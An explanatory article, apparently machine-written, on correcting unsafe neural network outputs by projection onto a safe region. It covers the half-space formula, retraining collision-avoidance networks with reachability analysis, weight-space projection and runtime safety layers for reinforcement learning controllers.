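# Correcting unsafe model outputs by projection onto a safe region

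## Constraints, safe regions and the nearest safe point

Projection onto a safe region corrects a trained model's output when it breaks a stated safety constraint, by replacing it with the nearest output that satisfies the constraint. The calculation needs only the output and the constraint, not the correct answer. Most of the research concerns neural networks that control machines or make plans. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) corrected a network for aircraft collision avoidance in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, and Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025) planned the motion of several vehicles at once in *Pinet*. Allen Goldstein pioneered the use of projection for constrained optimisation in 1964, according to the University of Washington lecture notes *The Gradient Projection Algorithm*.

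### Outputs, labels and constraints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as readings of position and speed, and returns a list of numbers. This list is a vector, y, which marks a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A network that drives a car might return a steering command and a speed, so each output is a point on a plane. A network used to choose among five manoeuvres might return a score for each, and the control system then picks the manoeuvre with the best score.

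Training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs do well by some measure. Often the measure is closeness to a label, the correct answer attached to a training input. In imitation learning, for instance, the label is the decision that turned out best in hindsight. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) describes both this approach and training without labels, which scores each output directly with a task cost. Both kinds of training aim for a good average, so a well-trained model can still produce a few dangerous outputs.

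A constraint is a statement about which outputs are acceptable. It divides the output space into a safe region, the set of outputs that satisfy every constraint, and an unsafe region containing the rest. Yang and colleagues define a safety property as a set of inputs paired with a set of outputs that are unsafe for those inputs. A network has the property if no input in the first set leads to an output in the second. The safe region can therefore change with the input, since a speed that is fine on an empty road is unsafe near a pedestrian. This definition doesn't use labels, which matters in practice because correcting a network's mistakes normally requires a safe model to copy from, and as Yang and colleagues point out, there usually isn't one.

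The simplest constraint is a linear inequality, a·y ≤ b, where a·y = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + …. The outputs that satisfy it form a half-space, which is all the points on one side of a flat boundary. If a = (1, 2) and b = 4, the safe region is y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 4. For example, y₁ could be how sharply a car turns and y₂ how fast it goes, in suitable units. The constraint then limits the two together, because a car that turns sharply at speed can roll over. The output (1, 1) is safe because it gives 3, while (3, 3) is unsafe because it gives 9, which is above the limit of 4.

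### Penalties and hard constraints

The common way to get a network to respect a constraint is to add a penalty for violations to its training objective, scaled by a weight chosen in advance. This is easy to do and works with almost any constraint, but it lets training accept violations in exchange for gains elsewhere in the objective. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. Under a fixed penalty, the model may produce a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, even though nobody stated or approved that trade.

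Choosing a better weight does not always help. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a problem in one variable: make cos x as small as possible for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is x = arcsin ε, exactly at the limit. Now drop the limit and minimise cos x + c sin x instead. Every weight c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies it at the worst possible value of cos x. At c = 1 the two wrong answers tie. The failure depends on the problem's curvature. In convex problems a suitable weight generally exists, but finding it can take many training runs. In a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to reach 70%, the same researchers tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below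 and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. (They grant that a finer search might have found a weight that worked.)

A hard constraint makes it impossible for the system to produce an output outside the safe region, whatever its weights or input. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) compared hard constraints with penalties on a simulated unicycle, a simple wheeled vehicle that had to get past two elliptical obstacles. The worst total violation along a trajectory was 157.62 for a plain network, 6.92 for a network trained with a penalty, and zero for a network with a hard constraint. The penalty reduced the worst total by about 96%, which would be good enough for a preference but not for a rule against collisions.

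Penalties do worst on inputs unlike the training data. In another of Min and Azizan's experiments, the networks learned a function on the interval from −2 to 2, but every training point lay between −1.2 and 1.2. The network with the penalty broke the constraints by more than the plain network did, with a maximum violation of 3.70 against 3.16. A penalty acts only where there are training points, so it did not constrain the network in the outer parts of the interval. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, also warn that penalties are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and *DiffSlack* (2026) adds that a penalty also depends on the choice of weights and the quality of the optimisation.

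Penalties are still appropriate for some problems. Ramirez and colleagues recommend them for soft preferences and for rough proxies with no clear threshold, where a hard constraint would impose a more precise limit than the problem has. Projection is for requirements that someone can write down and is not willing to trade off against other goals.

### The nearest safe point

Let C be the safe region and y the raw output of the network. The projection of y onto C is the point z in C that minimises ‖z − y‖, the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance:

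P(y) = argmin ‖z − y‖ over all z in C.

If y is already safe, the nearest safe point is y itself, so projection leaves it unchanged. If y is unsafe, projection makes the smallest change that removes the violation. The rationale for keeping the change small is that an unsafe output still reflects most of what the network has learned about the task.

For a half-space the answer is a short formula. Suppose y is unsafe, and call the excess e = a·y − b. A replacement y + d is safe only if the step d lowers a·y by at least e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a step of length ‖d‖ can change a·y by at most ‖a‖‖d‖, and it achieves that only when it runs parallel to a, which is at right angles to the boundary. So the shortest sufficient step has length e/‖a‖ and points directly against a, which makes it d = −(e/‖a‖²) a. With [t]₊ standing for the larger of t and 0, one expression covers safe and unsafe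 outputs alike:

P(y) = y − [(a·y − b)/‖a‖²]₊ a.

*PoSafeNet* (2026) derives the same rule for safety constraints on a control input, using a Lagrange multiplier instead of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Skaf (2005) checked the formula against a numerical solver on a half-space in ten dimensions, and the two agreed to within a millionth.

In the car example y = (3, 3), so a·y = 3 + 6 = 9 and the excess is 5. Since ‖a‖² = 1 + 4 = 5, the multiplier is 1, and the corrected output is (3, 3) − (1, 2) = (2, 1). At this point 2 + 2·1 = 4, so the constraint is active, meaning that it holds with equality and the point lies on the boundary. The car turns less sharply and drives more slowly, and speed falls by more because its coefficient in the constraint is twice as large. The distance moved is √5, about 2.24. Braking alone would have given (3, 0.5), which is also safe but is 2.5 away from y.

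However, which safe point is nearest depends on the units. If the engineers had recorded speed in units half as large, the raw output would be (3, 6), the constraint would be y₁ + y₂ ≤ 4, and the projection, converted back to the old units, would be (0.5, 1.75). The car and the rollover limit are the same, but this corrected command has a much smaller turn and a higher speed than the earlier one. The safety constraint does not determine which correction is better. A designer who cares more about one component can put a weight on changes to it. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) notes that this weighting amounts to a change of coordinates.

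The formula also works when the safe region changes with the input. Min and Azizan require the first number of an output to be at least x times the second, where x is the input. The raw output (3, 5) becomes (4, 4) at x = 1 and would become (4.4, 2.2) at x = 2.

Projection onto a few other shapes is just as easy. For a box, where each number has its own upper and lower limit, projection moves each number that is out of range to the limit it has passed. For a ball around the origin, it shortens any vector that is too long to the ball's radius. Regions with many flat sides usually need an iterative calculation. For all these shapes, the projection of an unsafe output lies exactly on the boundary, so a small numerical error can leave it just outside. This is one reason to add a margin.

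### When the nearest point exists, and when it jumps

A nearest point exists whenever the safe region is not empty and is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. The proof in the Washington notes picks any safe point and discards all those farther from y. The remaining set is closed and bounded, so the distance to y reaches its minimum there. A region that is not closed may have no nearest point. If the car's constraint were y₁ + 2y₂ < 4, which excludes the boundary, safe points could be arbitrarily close to (2, 1), but none would be the nearest.

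The nearest point is unique if the region is also convex, meaning it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Suppose two different safe points p and q were both nearest to y. Since p and q would be equally far from y, their midpoint would be closer to y than either. The midpoint is also safe by convexity, so p and q could not have been the nearest safe points. Half-spaces, boxes and balls are convex, and so is any region where several convex constraints all hold.

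Projection onto a closed convex set has a further property, non-expansiveness: it never increases the distance between two points. Chen (2024), in *Lecture 14*, proves it from a fact about angles. For every safe point s,

(P(y) − y)·(s − P(y)) ≥ 0,

so the step that brings y to the boundary never points against a further step into the region. If some safe s violated this, moving slightly from P(y) towards s would bring the point closer to y. Now take two raw outputs, x and y, and split the difference between them into two parts, P(x) − P(y) and whatever is left over. When one expands the squared length ‖x − y‖², the inequality makes the cross terms zero or positive. Hence ‖P(x) − P(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

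In the car example, (3, 3) and (4, 2) are about 1.41 apart, and their projections, (2, 1) and (3.2, 0.4), are about 1.34 apart. The distance can also shrink to zero, since (3, 3) and (4, 5) both project to (2, 1). A little noise in a controller's raw output therefore cannot cause a large swing in the corrected output. This guarantee applies only when both outputs are corrected against the same region. If the region shifts abruptly from one input to the next, the corrected output can shift with it. Chen draws a stronger conclusion from the same argument, that projection brings an unsafe output strictly closer to every safe point, which bears directly on accuracy.

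Much of this fails when the region is not convex. If an obstacle is straight ahead, for example, the car may have to steer at least 10 degrees to the left or right. Projection changes a raw command of 0.1 degrees right to 10 degrees right, and 0.1 degrees left to 10 degrees left, so a difference of 0.2 degrees grows to 20. A command of exactly zero is equally close to both safe angles, so the rule does not determine which to use. Averaging the two would be worse than choosing one at random, because the average steers the car at the obstacle.

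A point can have more than two nearest points in a set. *Geometric problems*, a chapter of Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization*, gives the example of the centre of a square, which has four nearest points on the square's outline, one in the middle of each side. The same chapter states a converse, that if every point has a unique nearest point in a set, the set must be closed and convex. So if a closed region is not convex, some point has more than one nearest point in it, however one computes the projection. Safety rules naturally produce such regions. For example, a rule that forbids a bounded block of outputs and allows everything around it leaves a safe region with a hole.

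One solution is to work within a convex part of the region, for example by deciding beforehand to pass on the left. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) similarly builds a convex approximation inside the non-convex constraints of electricity networks. This restriction excludes some safe outputs.

### Three views of what to do with a correction

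Researchers use this geometry in different ways. Yang and colleagues retrain the network with corrected outputs as its targets, so that it stops producing unsafe ones. Grontas and colleagues add a projection layer at the end of the network, which corrects every output during both training and use. Schneider and Kuhn pull each output towards an anchor point known to lie strictly inside the safe region, so that the result ends up in the interior rather than on the boundary.

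## The case for retraining the network on its own corrected outputs

A projection layer has to run every time the network does, and it leaves the network itself as unsafe as before. Retraining removes the fault from the weights before anyone uses the network, and the retrained network is as small and fast as the original. Size matters in aircraft collision avoidance, the main test case for the approach, because networks are used there to save memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how small networks replaced lookup tables of several gigabytes in ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft.

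Retraining is difficult because it needs target outputs. *PRUNE* (2025) defines neural network repair in the usual way, as changing a network until it predicts the correct labels for the inputs on which it misbehaves. Yang and colleagues instead derive the targets from the safety rule. Their program finds all the inputs on which the network breaks the rule, moves each unsafe output just past the nearest boundary of the unsafe region, and trains the network to produce the moved outputs. It repeats this until a complete check finds no unsafe inputs.

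### Finding every unsafe input

Random tests can't show that a network is safe, because they may miss small regions of unsafe inputs. Yang and colleagues therefore use exact reachability analysis, which calculates the set of all outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs. Their version works for networks of ReLU neurons, which return the input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and so are linear on either side of zero.

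The calculation starts with the set of inputs to which the safety rule applies, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each number. The program tracks this set through the network layer by layer, storing it as a polytope (a flat-sided convex body) with a list of its corners. Each layer first multiplies by its weights and adds a constant, which moves the corners but leaves the pattern of faces unchanged. The program then processes the layer's neurons one at a time. If the whole set lies on a neuron's positive side, nothing changes. If it lies on the negative side, that coordinate becomes zero for every point. If the set straddles zero, the program cuts it in two and treats the halves separately.

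By the last layer, the original box has split into pieces, and the network is linear on each one. The program intersects each output piece with the unsafe region. Because the network is linear there, the program can trace any overlap back to the exact set of inputs that produced it. This gives all the unsafe inputs, as polytopes with known corners, along with the unsafe output at each corner.

Each cut can double the number of pieces, so a network with n neurons could in principle produce 2ⁿ of them, or about 10⁹⁰ for a collision avoidance network with 300 neurons. Real networks produce far fewer, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. Yang and colleagues save some work with a quick preliminary test that computes a convex set slightly larger than the true set of outputs. If this larger set avoids the unsafe region, the program drops the piece without analysing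 it further. On networks that land a simulated rocket, the test made the analysis 4.7 times as fast on average and cut peak memory by about 64%. It made no clear difference on collision avoidance networks.

### From an unsafe output to a corrected target

The projection here differs from projection onto a convex safe region, where a corrected output has to satisfy every constraint at once. In this method the unsafe region is the convex one. It contains the outputs that satisfy a₁·y ≤ b₁, a₂·y ≤ b₂ and so on, all together, and an output becomes safe as soon as it breaks any one of these inequalities. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as for a half-space, the shortest step that reaches the boundary of inequality j has length

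(bⱼ − aⱼ·y)/‖aⱼ‖.

The shortest way out of the unsafe region is the step to its nearest facet, or flat face. To find it, the program does one short distance calculation for each facet and keeps the nearest. The step cannot hit another facet first, because that facet would then be nearer.

Call this step Δy, so that y + Δy lies on the boundary. Yang and colleagues set the corrected target a little further on, at

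ŷ = y + (1+α)Δy,

where α is a very small positive number. This is a margin-shifted projection. Its margin is α‖Δy‖, which grows with the size of the violation, whereas a fixed margin would be the same for every output. An output exactly on the boundary has Δy = 0 and gets no margin at all.

The nearest facet may be the wrong choice when the unsafe region is a union of several convex sets, which Yang and colleagues also allow. Suppose one obstacle blocks steering angles from 10 degrees left to 2 degrees right, and a second blocks angles from 1 to 10 degrees right. For a raw command of zero, the nearest edge of the first range is 2 degrees right, which is inside the second range. The nearest way past both obstacles is 10 degrees on either side. A program must therefore test each candidate against every part of the unsafe region. It must also test the point after the extra step that adds the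 margin, since that step can move an output out of one part and into another.

With two or more outputs, these tests may still miss the nearest safe point, because it can lie in a corner where facets of two different parts meet. An exact method would choose one facet to cross from each part, find the nearest point beyond all the chosen facets, repeat this for every combination of facets, and keep the closest result. Two parts with four facets each would give 16 combinations.

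### A worked example

HorizontalCAS is a collision avoidance system related to ACAS Xu, and its code and training data are public. Its networks return a score for each of five advisories, and the aircraft follows the advisory with the highest score. "Clear of conflict" means that no manoeuvre is needed. One safety rule that Yang and colleagues wrote for these networks is that clear of conflict must not score lowest when the other aircraft is at least 50,000 feet away and much slower. The unsafe region has four facets, one for each advisory that clear of conflict could tie with.

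Suppose the network returns the raw scores below. The shortest way to make two scores equal is to move each by half their difference, so the distance to a tie between 0.10 and a score s is (s − 0.10)/√2.

| Advisory | Raw score | Distance to a tie | Corrected score (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 0.10 | – | 0.1825 |
| Weak right | 0.30 | 0.141 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.25 | 0.106 | 0.1675 |
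| Weak left | 0.40 | 0.212 | 0.40 |
| Strong left | 0.35 | 0.177 | 0.35 |

The nearest tie is with strong right. Reaching it requires Δy = (0.075, 0, −0.075, 0, 0), and setting α = 0.1 increases the size of each nonzero change to 0.0825. Strong right then has the lowest score, so the output satisfies the rule.

But the rule doesn't concern strong right, which lost its place only because it had the next lowest score. Raising only the score for clear of conflict, to just above 0.25, would also have worked and left the other four scores unchanged, though it takes a step of 0.15 instead of 0.106. The correction doesn't change the aircraft's behaviour either, because weak left has the highest score before and after it. A slow aircraft more than nine miles away may well require no manoeuvre. The constraint excludes one ranking but doesn't show which of the others is correct.

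The same thing happened when Yang and colleagues used their 2022 version of the method to repair an ACAS Xu network that wrongly ranked "clear of conflict" as the worst option. In most of the violations, the fifth advisory ranked next to it, so the repair changed the fifth advisory's score more than the others.

A repaired network also inherits any mistake in the rule. Another HorizontalCAS rule applies when two aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,740 feet per second, about a second from meeting. As printed in the 2021 paper, this rule also requires that "clear of conflict", meaning no manoeuvre is needed, not score lowest. Because HorizontalCAS chooses the advisory with the highest score, the rule prohibits the network from ranking "clear of conflict" last just before a collision. The wording would make sense for ACAS Xu,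 which chooses the lowest score. Yang and colleagues modelled their rules on the ACAS Xu ones, so they probably made a slip when adapting them. Reachability analysis can't catch such an error, because it takes the rule as given.

### Training until the check passes

In the 2021 version, the program adds the corrected corners and corners from the safe pieces to the original training data, and continues training on the enlarged set. It then analyses the new network from scratch, and repeats these steps until the analysis finds no unsafe inputs and accuracy is above a chosen threshold. The 2022 version can work without training data, by minimising only the total distance between the network's outputs at the unsafe corners and their corrected targets. A variant called minimal repair also minimises a weighted error on the original data, to keep the network close to its old behaviour.

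Yang and colleagues justify training on corners by arguing that the worst violation always occurs at one. This is true if the unsafe region has a single flat boundary, but it can be false if the region has more than one. For example, suppose the first of three scores must not be the lowest, and part of the output set is a straight line from (0, 0.1, 1) to (0, 1, 0.1). Both ends are about 0.07 inside the unsafe region, but the midpoint, (0, 0.55, 0.55), is about 0.39 inside.

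Even after the outputs at both ends are corrected, the outputs between them may still be unsafe. With α = 0.1, the targets are (0.055, 0.045, 1) and (0.055, 1, 0.045), which are both safe because the first score is not the lowest. But if the network stays linear between them, its output halfway is (0.055, 0.5225, 0.5225), and the first score is lowest again. Averaging a left turn and a right turn around an obstacle fails in the same way. The next round of analysis would find the remaining violation, so the final result is not affected, but the process can take more rounds.

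*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) shows that corrected targets can achieve little without such a check. As a baseline for their own method, Francobaldi and Lombardi moved each unsafe training label to the nearest safe point and trained an ordinary network on the result. On synthetic regression tasks with randomly generated linear constraints, these networks still violated the constraints on more than half of the test inputs in the worst cases. Yang and colleagues instead correct the network's own outputs and keep doing so as the network changes. Even so, the baseline's results suggest that the safety of their repaired networks comes mainly from the repeated analysis, which determines when training can stop.

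There is no proof that the loop stops. In the 2022 experiments, Yang and colleagues capped it at 100 rounds, with up to 200 passes of training in each round. When training without data, they kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, at 0.001. With only the unsafe outputs to guide training, larger changes might have damaged behaviour that was already safe.

### Results on collision avoidance

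For the HorizontalCAS experiment, Yang and colleagues trained all 45 networks in the system with its standard settings and checked them against three safety rules. Eleven broke at least one. The program repaired all eleven, nine of them in under a minute each and the slowest in 18 minutes. Accuracy on the advisories rose in ten of the repaired networks, by up to 2.25 percentage points, and fell by 0.31 points in the other. The corrections themselves may not have caused the rise, because the repaired networks also got more training on the original data and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

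The ACAS Xu experiment compared the 2022 version with ART, an earlier method that also trains networks to meet safety rules. ART works with convex sets that are larger than the true sets of outputs, and an optional refinement makes them tighter. Yang and colleagues ran both methods on the 35 ACAS Xu networks that broke a rule:

| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
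| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Yang and colleagues, no training data | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Yang and colleagues, minimal repair | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that ART loses accuracy because its oversized sets include outputs the network never produces, so ART changes behaviour that was already safe. In some ART runs, accuracy fell below 20% at the start before recovering. Refinement improves ART's results, which fits this explanation. Minimal repair has a slight advantage in the table because its results are the best of six settings for each network, whereas repair without data used a single setting throughout.

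Accuracy here means agreement with the original network. The ACAS Xu training data is not public, so Yang and colleagues sampled 5,000 test inputs and took the original network's answers as correct. An accuracy of 99.74% therefore means that a repaired network disagreed with the original on about 13 test inputs, compared with about 190 for ART with refinement. This is a fair measure of how much a repair changes the network's answers, but it can't show whether the advice got better or worse, because a repaired network that corrected one of the original's mistakes would score lower.

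For this system, the right answers are in the tables that the networks compress. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a design that stores the table entries for selected boxes of inputs alongside the network. When an input falls in one of these boxes, the system returns the table's advisory and skips the network. In an earlier study of the design, the stored extracts took up 162 and 39 kilobytes, compared with more than 100 megabytes of network parameters. Anyone with access to the tables could also use them as training targets, which would give the correct advisory where projection gives only the nearest permitted one. The case for label-free correction is stronger for controllers that learn by trial and error, since they have no such table.

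Exact analysis was slow for two of the 35 networks, whose rules cover much larger sets of inputs than the rules for the others. Repairing these two took 7,173 and 3,635 seconds (about two hours and one hour), while ART needed little more than a minute for each. On the other 33 networks, the exact method took 66 seconds on average, slightly less than ART. An hour or two is acceptable for a repair that happens once before deployment. But these networks are small, with 300 neurons and five inputs, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

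### Penalties where projection is a poor guide

Yang and colleagues also repaired controllers that land a rocket on a moving barge. These were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions in a simulated environment. Under one rule, when the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees to one side and is turning further that way, the main engine's angle and the side thrusters must not both push in the direction of the tilt.

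Here, penalties replaced projection. The analysis still finds every unsafe state, but the program then runs the simulation from the corners of the unsafe regions and gives a large negative reward whenever the controller takes a forbidden action. According to the paper, the controller can then learn safety together with the task. The nearest safe action would also be a poor target. Projection would move whichever control was closer to zero just past it, which satisfies the rule, but the rocket would keep tilting.

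The program repaired three controllers five times each, and all 15 runs produced a controller that passed the check. The change in average reward ranged from −16.5% to +8.8%, and the repairs took 5 to 44 minutes. Yang and colleagues report that fixing one rule sometimes made the controller break the other. The two rules apply to neighbouring states and require opposite actions, so a change meant for one set of states spread to the other. This didn't happen in HorizontalCAS, where the rules cover inputs that are far apart.

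Penalties can also work without labels in supervised repair. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) turns the safety rule into a function that is negative exactly when an output is unsafe. An optimisation program searches for the inputs where this function is lowest, which are the worst violations. Training then resumes on the original objective plus a penalty for each violation found. Each penalty's weight starts at 1 and doubles whenever the violation remains after a round of training, so nobody has to guess the right weight in advance. When the search finds no more violations, a separate verifier checks the whole network.

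This method has no corrected target, but the direction of the correction is often the same. In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, so the rule against ranking clear of conflict last means that its score must not be the highest. The corresponding function is the highest of the other four scores minus the score for clear of conflict. To increase it, training lowers the score for clear of conflict and raises the highest of the other four, the same two scores that projection would change. The choice of advisory is as arbitrary as before. The penalty allows training to end at any safe output, but it stops acting at the boundary and so provides no margin.

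SpecRepair repaired 28 of 36 ACAS Xu cases within a three-hour limit, with a median accuracy of 99.5%, again measured as agreement with the original network. Six cases ran out of time, and the verifier was inconclusive on the other two. The failures include the two networks that took Yang and colleagues one and two hours. The search for violations is fast and works on networks too large for exact analysis, but the final verifier must still cover every input.

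When the controlled system's behaviour is known, training can use more information than the constraint alone. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to plan a sequence of control actions by simulating each plan and scoring it on the control objective and on constraint violations. This requires no labels either, and the objective distinguishes good safe actions from bad ones, which projection can't do. But it requires a model of the system, and training doesn't guarantee that the plans are safe. A filter therefore checks each plan during use and substitutes a stored safe plan if necessary. In tests on four systems, the filter accepted 97.2% to 99.1% of the networks' plans.

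### Projecting the weights

Projection can also act on a network's weights, finding the smallest change that makes the network safe. This method needs no target outputs. It is very hard to apply to an ordinary network, since even checking whether one setting of the weights is safe is NP-hard.

Francobaldi and Lombardi avoid the difficulty by changing the network's design. They clip the values of the last hidden layer between a floor and a ceiling, which are both simple functions of the input. The output is then a linear function of numbers that lie in a known box. To check safety, a program only has to consider this box and the last set of weights, however complicated the rest of the network is. If it finds a point in the box that would give an unsafe output, it adds the point to a list and moves the last weights to the nearest values that make every listed point safe.

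The check is conservative, and a safe network can fail it because the box contains combinations of values that the network may never produce. In the experiments, however, every network trained this way eventually passed, with slightly lower accuracy than the baselines. These networks took about twice as long to run as ordinary ones. Francobaldi and Lombardi also corrected the outputs of an ordinary network one at a time. On classification tasks where certain labels must not occur together, each correction is an NP-hard problem, and solving it made the network up to 8,192 times slower. Constraints of this kind are the strongest practical reason to deal with safety during training.

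Other methods in this group start from a network that is already safe and keep it safe as it learns something new. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) computes a box around the current weights in which every network is safe, and clips the weights back into the box after each training step. Its controllers choose the action with the highest probability. If a state has m safe actions with a combined probability above m/(m+1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(m+1). The unsafe actions have a combined probability below 1/(m+1), so the controller chooses a safe one. The combined probability of the safe actions varies smoothly with the weights, which makes it possible to compute a box on which it stays above m/(m+1).

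The method was tested on a small grid of ice with holes. A controller first learned one map and then trained on another with the holes in different places. After ordinary further training, it chose a safe move in 88% of the first map's squares where some move was unsafe. A penalty on changing the weights that mattered most for the first map raised this to 94%, and the box kept it at 100%. The controller learned the new map perfectly in all three cases. The guarantee depends on a list of every state in which some action is unsafe, so it applies only to problems with a finite number of states.

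Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, handle continuous states, with weaker guarantees. They measure safety by running the controller on a fixed set of scenarios, which gives a list of numbers g(θ) that must all be zero or below, where θ stands for the weights. A change Δθ in the weights is acceptable if, for each of these numbers,

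g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δθ + (ℓ/2)‖Δθ‖² ≤ 0.

The first two terms predict the new safety value, and the third allows for the error in that prediction, where ℓ bounds how sharply g can curve. The program can't calculate the gradient ∇g directly, so it estimates a cautious version of the condition from the measured effects of recent changes. It then projects each training step onto the set of acceptable changes.

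The controller begins as a simple one known to be safe, plus a network that outputs zero. An acceptable step keeps a safe controller safe, so by induction the controller remains safe as long as every step is acceptable. This argument covers only the chosen scenarios and assumes that ℓ is large enough, although the program raises ℓ and tries again whenever a new controller fails a scenario. In one experiment, a deliberately harmful expert provided the training signal, and the controller moved towards the expert's behaviour but could still stabilise the system wherever the original controller could.

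Neither method can replace repair, because both must start from a safe network. Anisimov and colleagues point out that no safe box can exist around unsafe weights. The methods would be useful after a repair, when further training might otherwise bring the fault back.

### Local repairs and changing constraints

Recent work on controllers questions one assumption behind retraining, which is that the fault lies in the step where the rule is broken. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) class the method of Yang and colleagues as a single-step repair and give the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to stop in time. Every action available at that moment leads to a collision, so there is no safe output to project onto. The mistake happened earlier, when the car was going too fast but had not yet broken any rule.

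ReachECO, a program by Kresse and colleagues, follows the set of possible states forward in time until some of them become unsafe. It then looks for other actions that would have avoided this. If there are none at that step, it goes back one step and looks for an action that leaves a safe way to continue for one step longer. It keeps going back until it finds one or reaches the starting states. The program works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each. A repair changes the action in particular cells and leaves the others unchanged, whereas retraining can alter the controller anywhere and introduce new failures. Kresse and colleagues prove that their procedure always ends, though it may not find a repair. In tests, it repaired unsafe controllers for three simulated tasks.

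Retraining also assumes that there is time to do it. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) considers a controller already in use when new obstacles appear. The controller comes with a certificate, a function that proves its safety, and both have to change together. Retraining them as a whole often failed to produce a verified result as the obstacles accumulated, while a local repair restored safety for every obstacle within the time available. If the local region was too small, there might be no solution, and if it was too large, the calculation became slow or ran out of time.

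Raising the learning rate didn't speed up the full retraining. At 0.00001, successful runs took about as long as in the main experiment. At 0.0001 and 0.001, all the runs on 20 combinations of task and obstacles timed out without producing a verified controller. A network's weights encode one particular set of constraints, so every change to the constraints requires another round of training and verification.

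## The case for correcting each output as it is produced

A projection layer takes the constraints as an input each time it runs, so when a new obstacle appears, it corrects the next output to avoid it without any retraining. The network's uncorrected outputs may suit the changed task less well, but the corrected outputs are still safe.

The layer can also protect against inputs nobody anticipated, because it checks only the output that the network has just produced. If it has the right constraint for each input, it works with a network of any size and on inputs unlike any in the training data. Retraining, by contrast, has to make every possible input lead to a safe output, which is why Yang and colleagues need a complete analysis of the network.

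Correction also lets an ordinary training algorithm search all settings of the network's weights for the one that performs best, because every setting gives safe outputs. In the layer that Grontas and colleagues propose, the constraints determine which outputs are allowed, and the objective determines which of those are preferred. Training can't violate the constraints to improve the objective, as it can when violations only add a penalty.

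The argument is strongest for controllers that learn on a real machine. In reinforcement learning, a controller can't learn from a penalty to avoid a dangerous action until it has taken that action, usually many times. Repairing the finished network would be too late, because the damage happens during training.

### The 2018 safety layer

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) wanted a controller that would break no constraints, even while learning. One of their examples is a data centre's cooling system, where temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed limits. They call such measured quantities safety signals.

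The limit applies to the signal, but the layer can only change the action, so it needs to know how one affects the other. Dalal and colleagues predict the signal at the next step as

c(s) + g(s)·u,

where s is the current state, c(s) is the signal's current value and u is the action. A small neural network calculates g(s), which gives the signal's sensitivity to each number in the action. These sensitivities can depend on the state in complicated ways, but in any one state the prediction is linear in the action. A limit C on the signal therefore becomes g(s)·u ≤ C − c(s), which is a half-space of safe actions.

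If the controller proposes an action p, the layer looks for the action u that minimises ½‖u − p‖² and keeps every predicted signal within its limit. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. An earlier system for robots, *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017), solved the full program at every step, typically in about five iterations. It also relied on experts to write the robot's constraints by hand.

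Dalal and colleagues learned the constraints from data and avoided the iterative solver by assuming that at most one constraint is active at a time. Their layer calculates a multiplier for each constraint i,

λᵢ = [(gᵢ·p + cᵢ − Cᵢ)/‖gᵢ‖²]₊,

picks the constraint with the largest multiplier, and returns p − λᵢgᵢ. This is the half-space formula applied to a single constraint, and it takes three lines of code. Suppose a ball is at position 0.7, the limit is 0.9, and each unit of speed moves it 0.1 by the next step. A proposed speed of 3 would take it to 1.0, an excess of 0.1. The multiplier is 0.1/0.01 = 10, and the corrected speed is 3 − 10 × 0.1 = 2, which takes the ball exactly to the limit.

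They also tried a more flexible network that took the state and the action together as input. It corrected unsafe actions too, but each correction required gradient descent, which was slow, needed careful tuning and could stop at a local optimum.

### Four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues trained the linear model on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. A network with ten hidden neurons was enough. When they instead held one random action fixed throughout each episode, the safety layer worked less well because the data was less varied, even though the model's predictions were more accurate.

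In two of the tasks, the controller set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a moving target, either along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it fired the engines of a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Leaving the safe region ended the episode. The layer used slightly tighter limits than the real ones to leave room for braking.

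The researchers compared the safety layer against the same learning algorithm on its own and against a version penalized for coming near a boundary. They ran each method with 10 random seeds per task. None of the 40 runs with the safety layer had a violation. They tried six widths for the zone where the penalty applied. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best width varied across tasks without a clear pattern.

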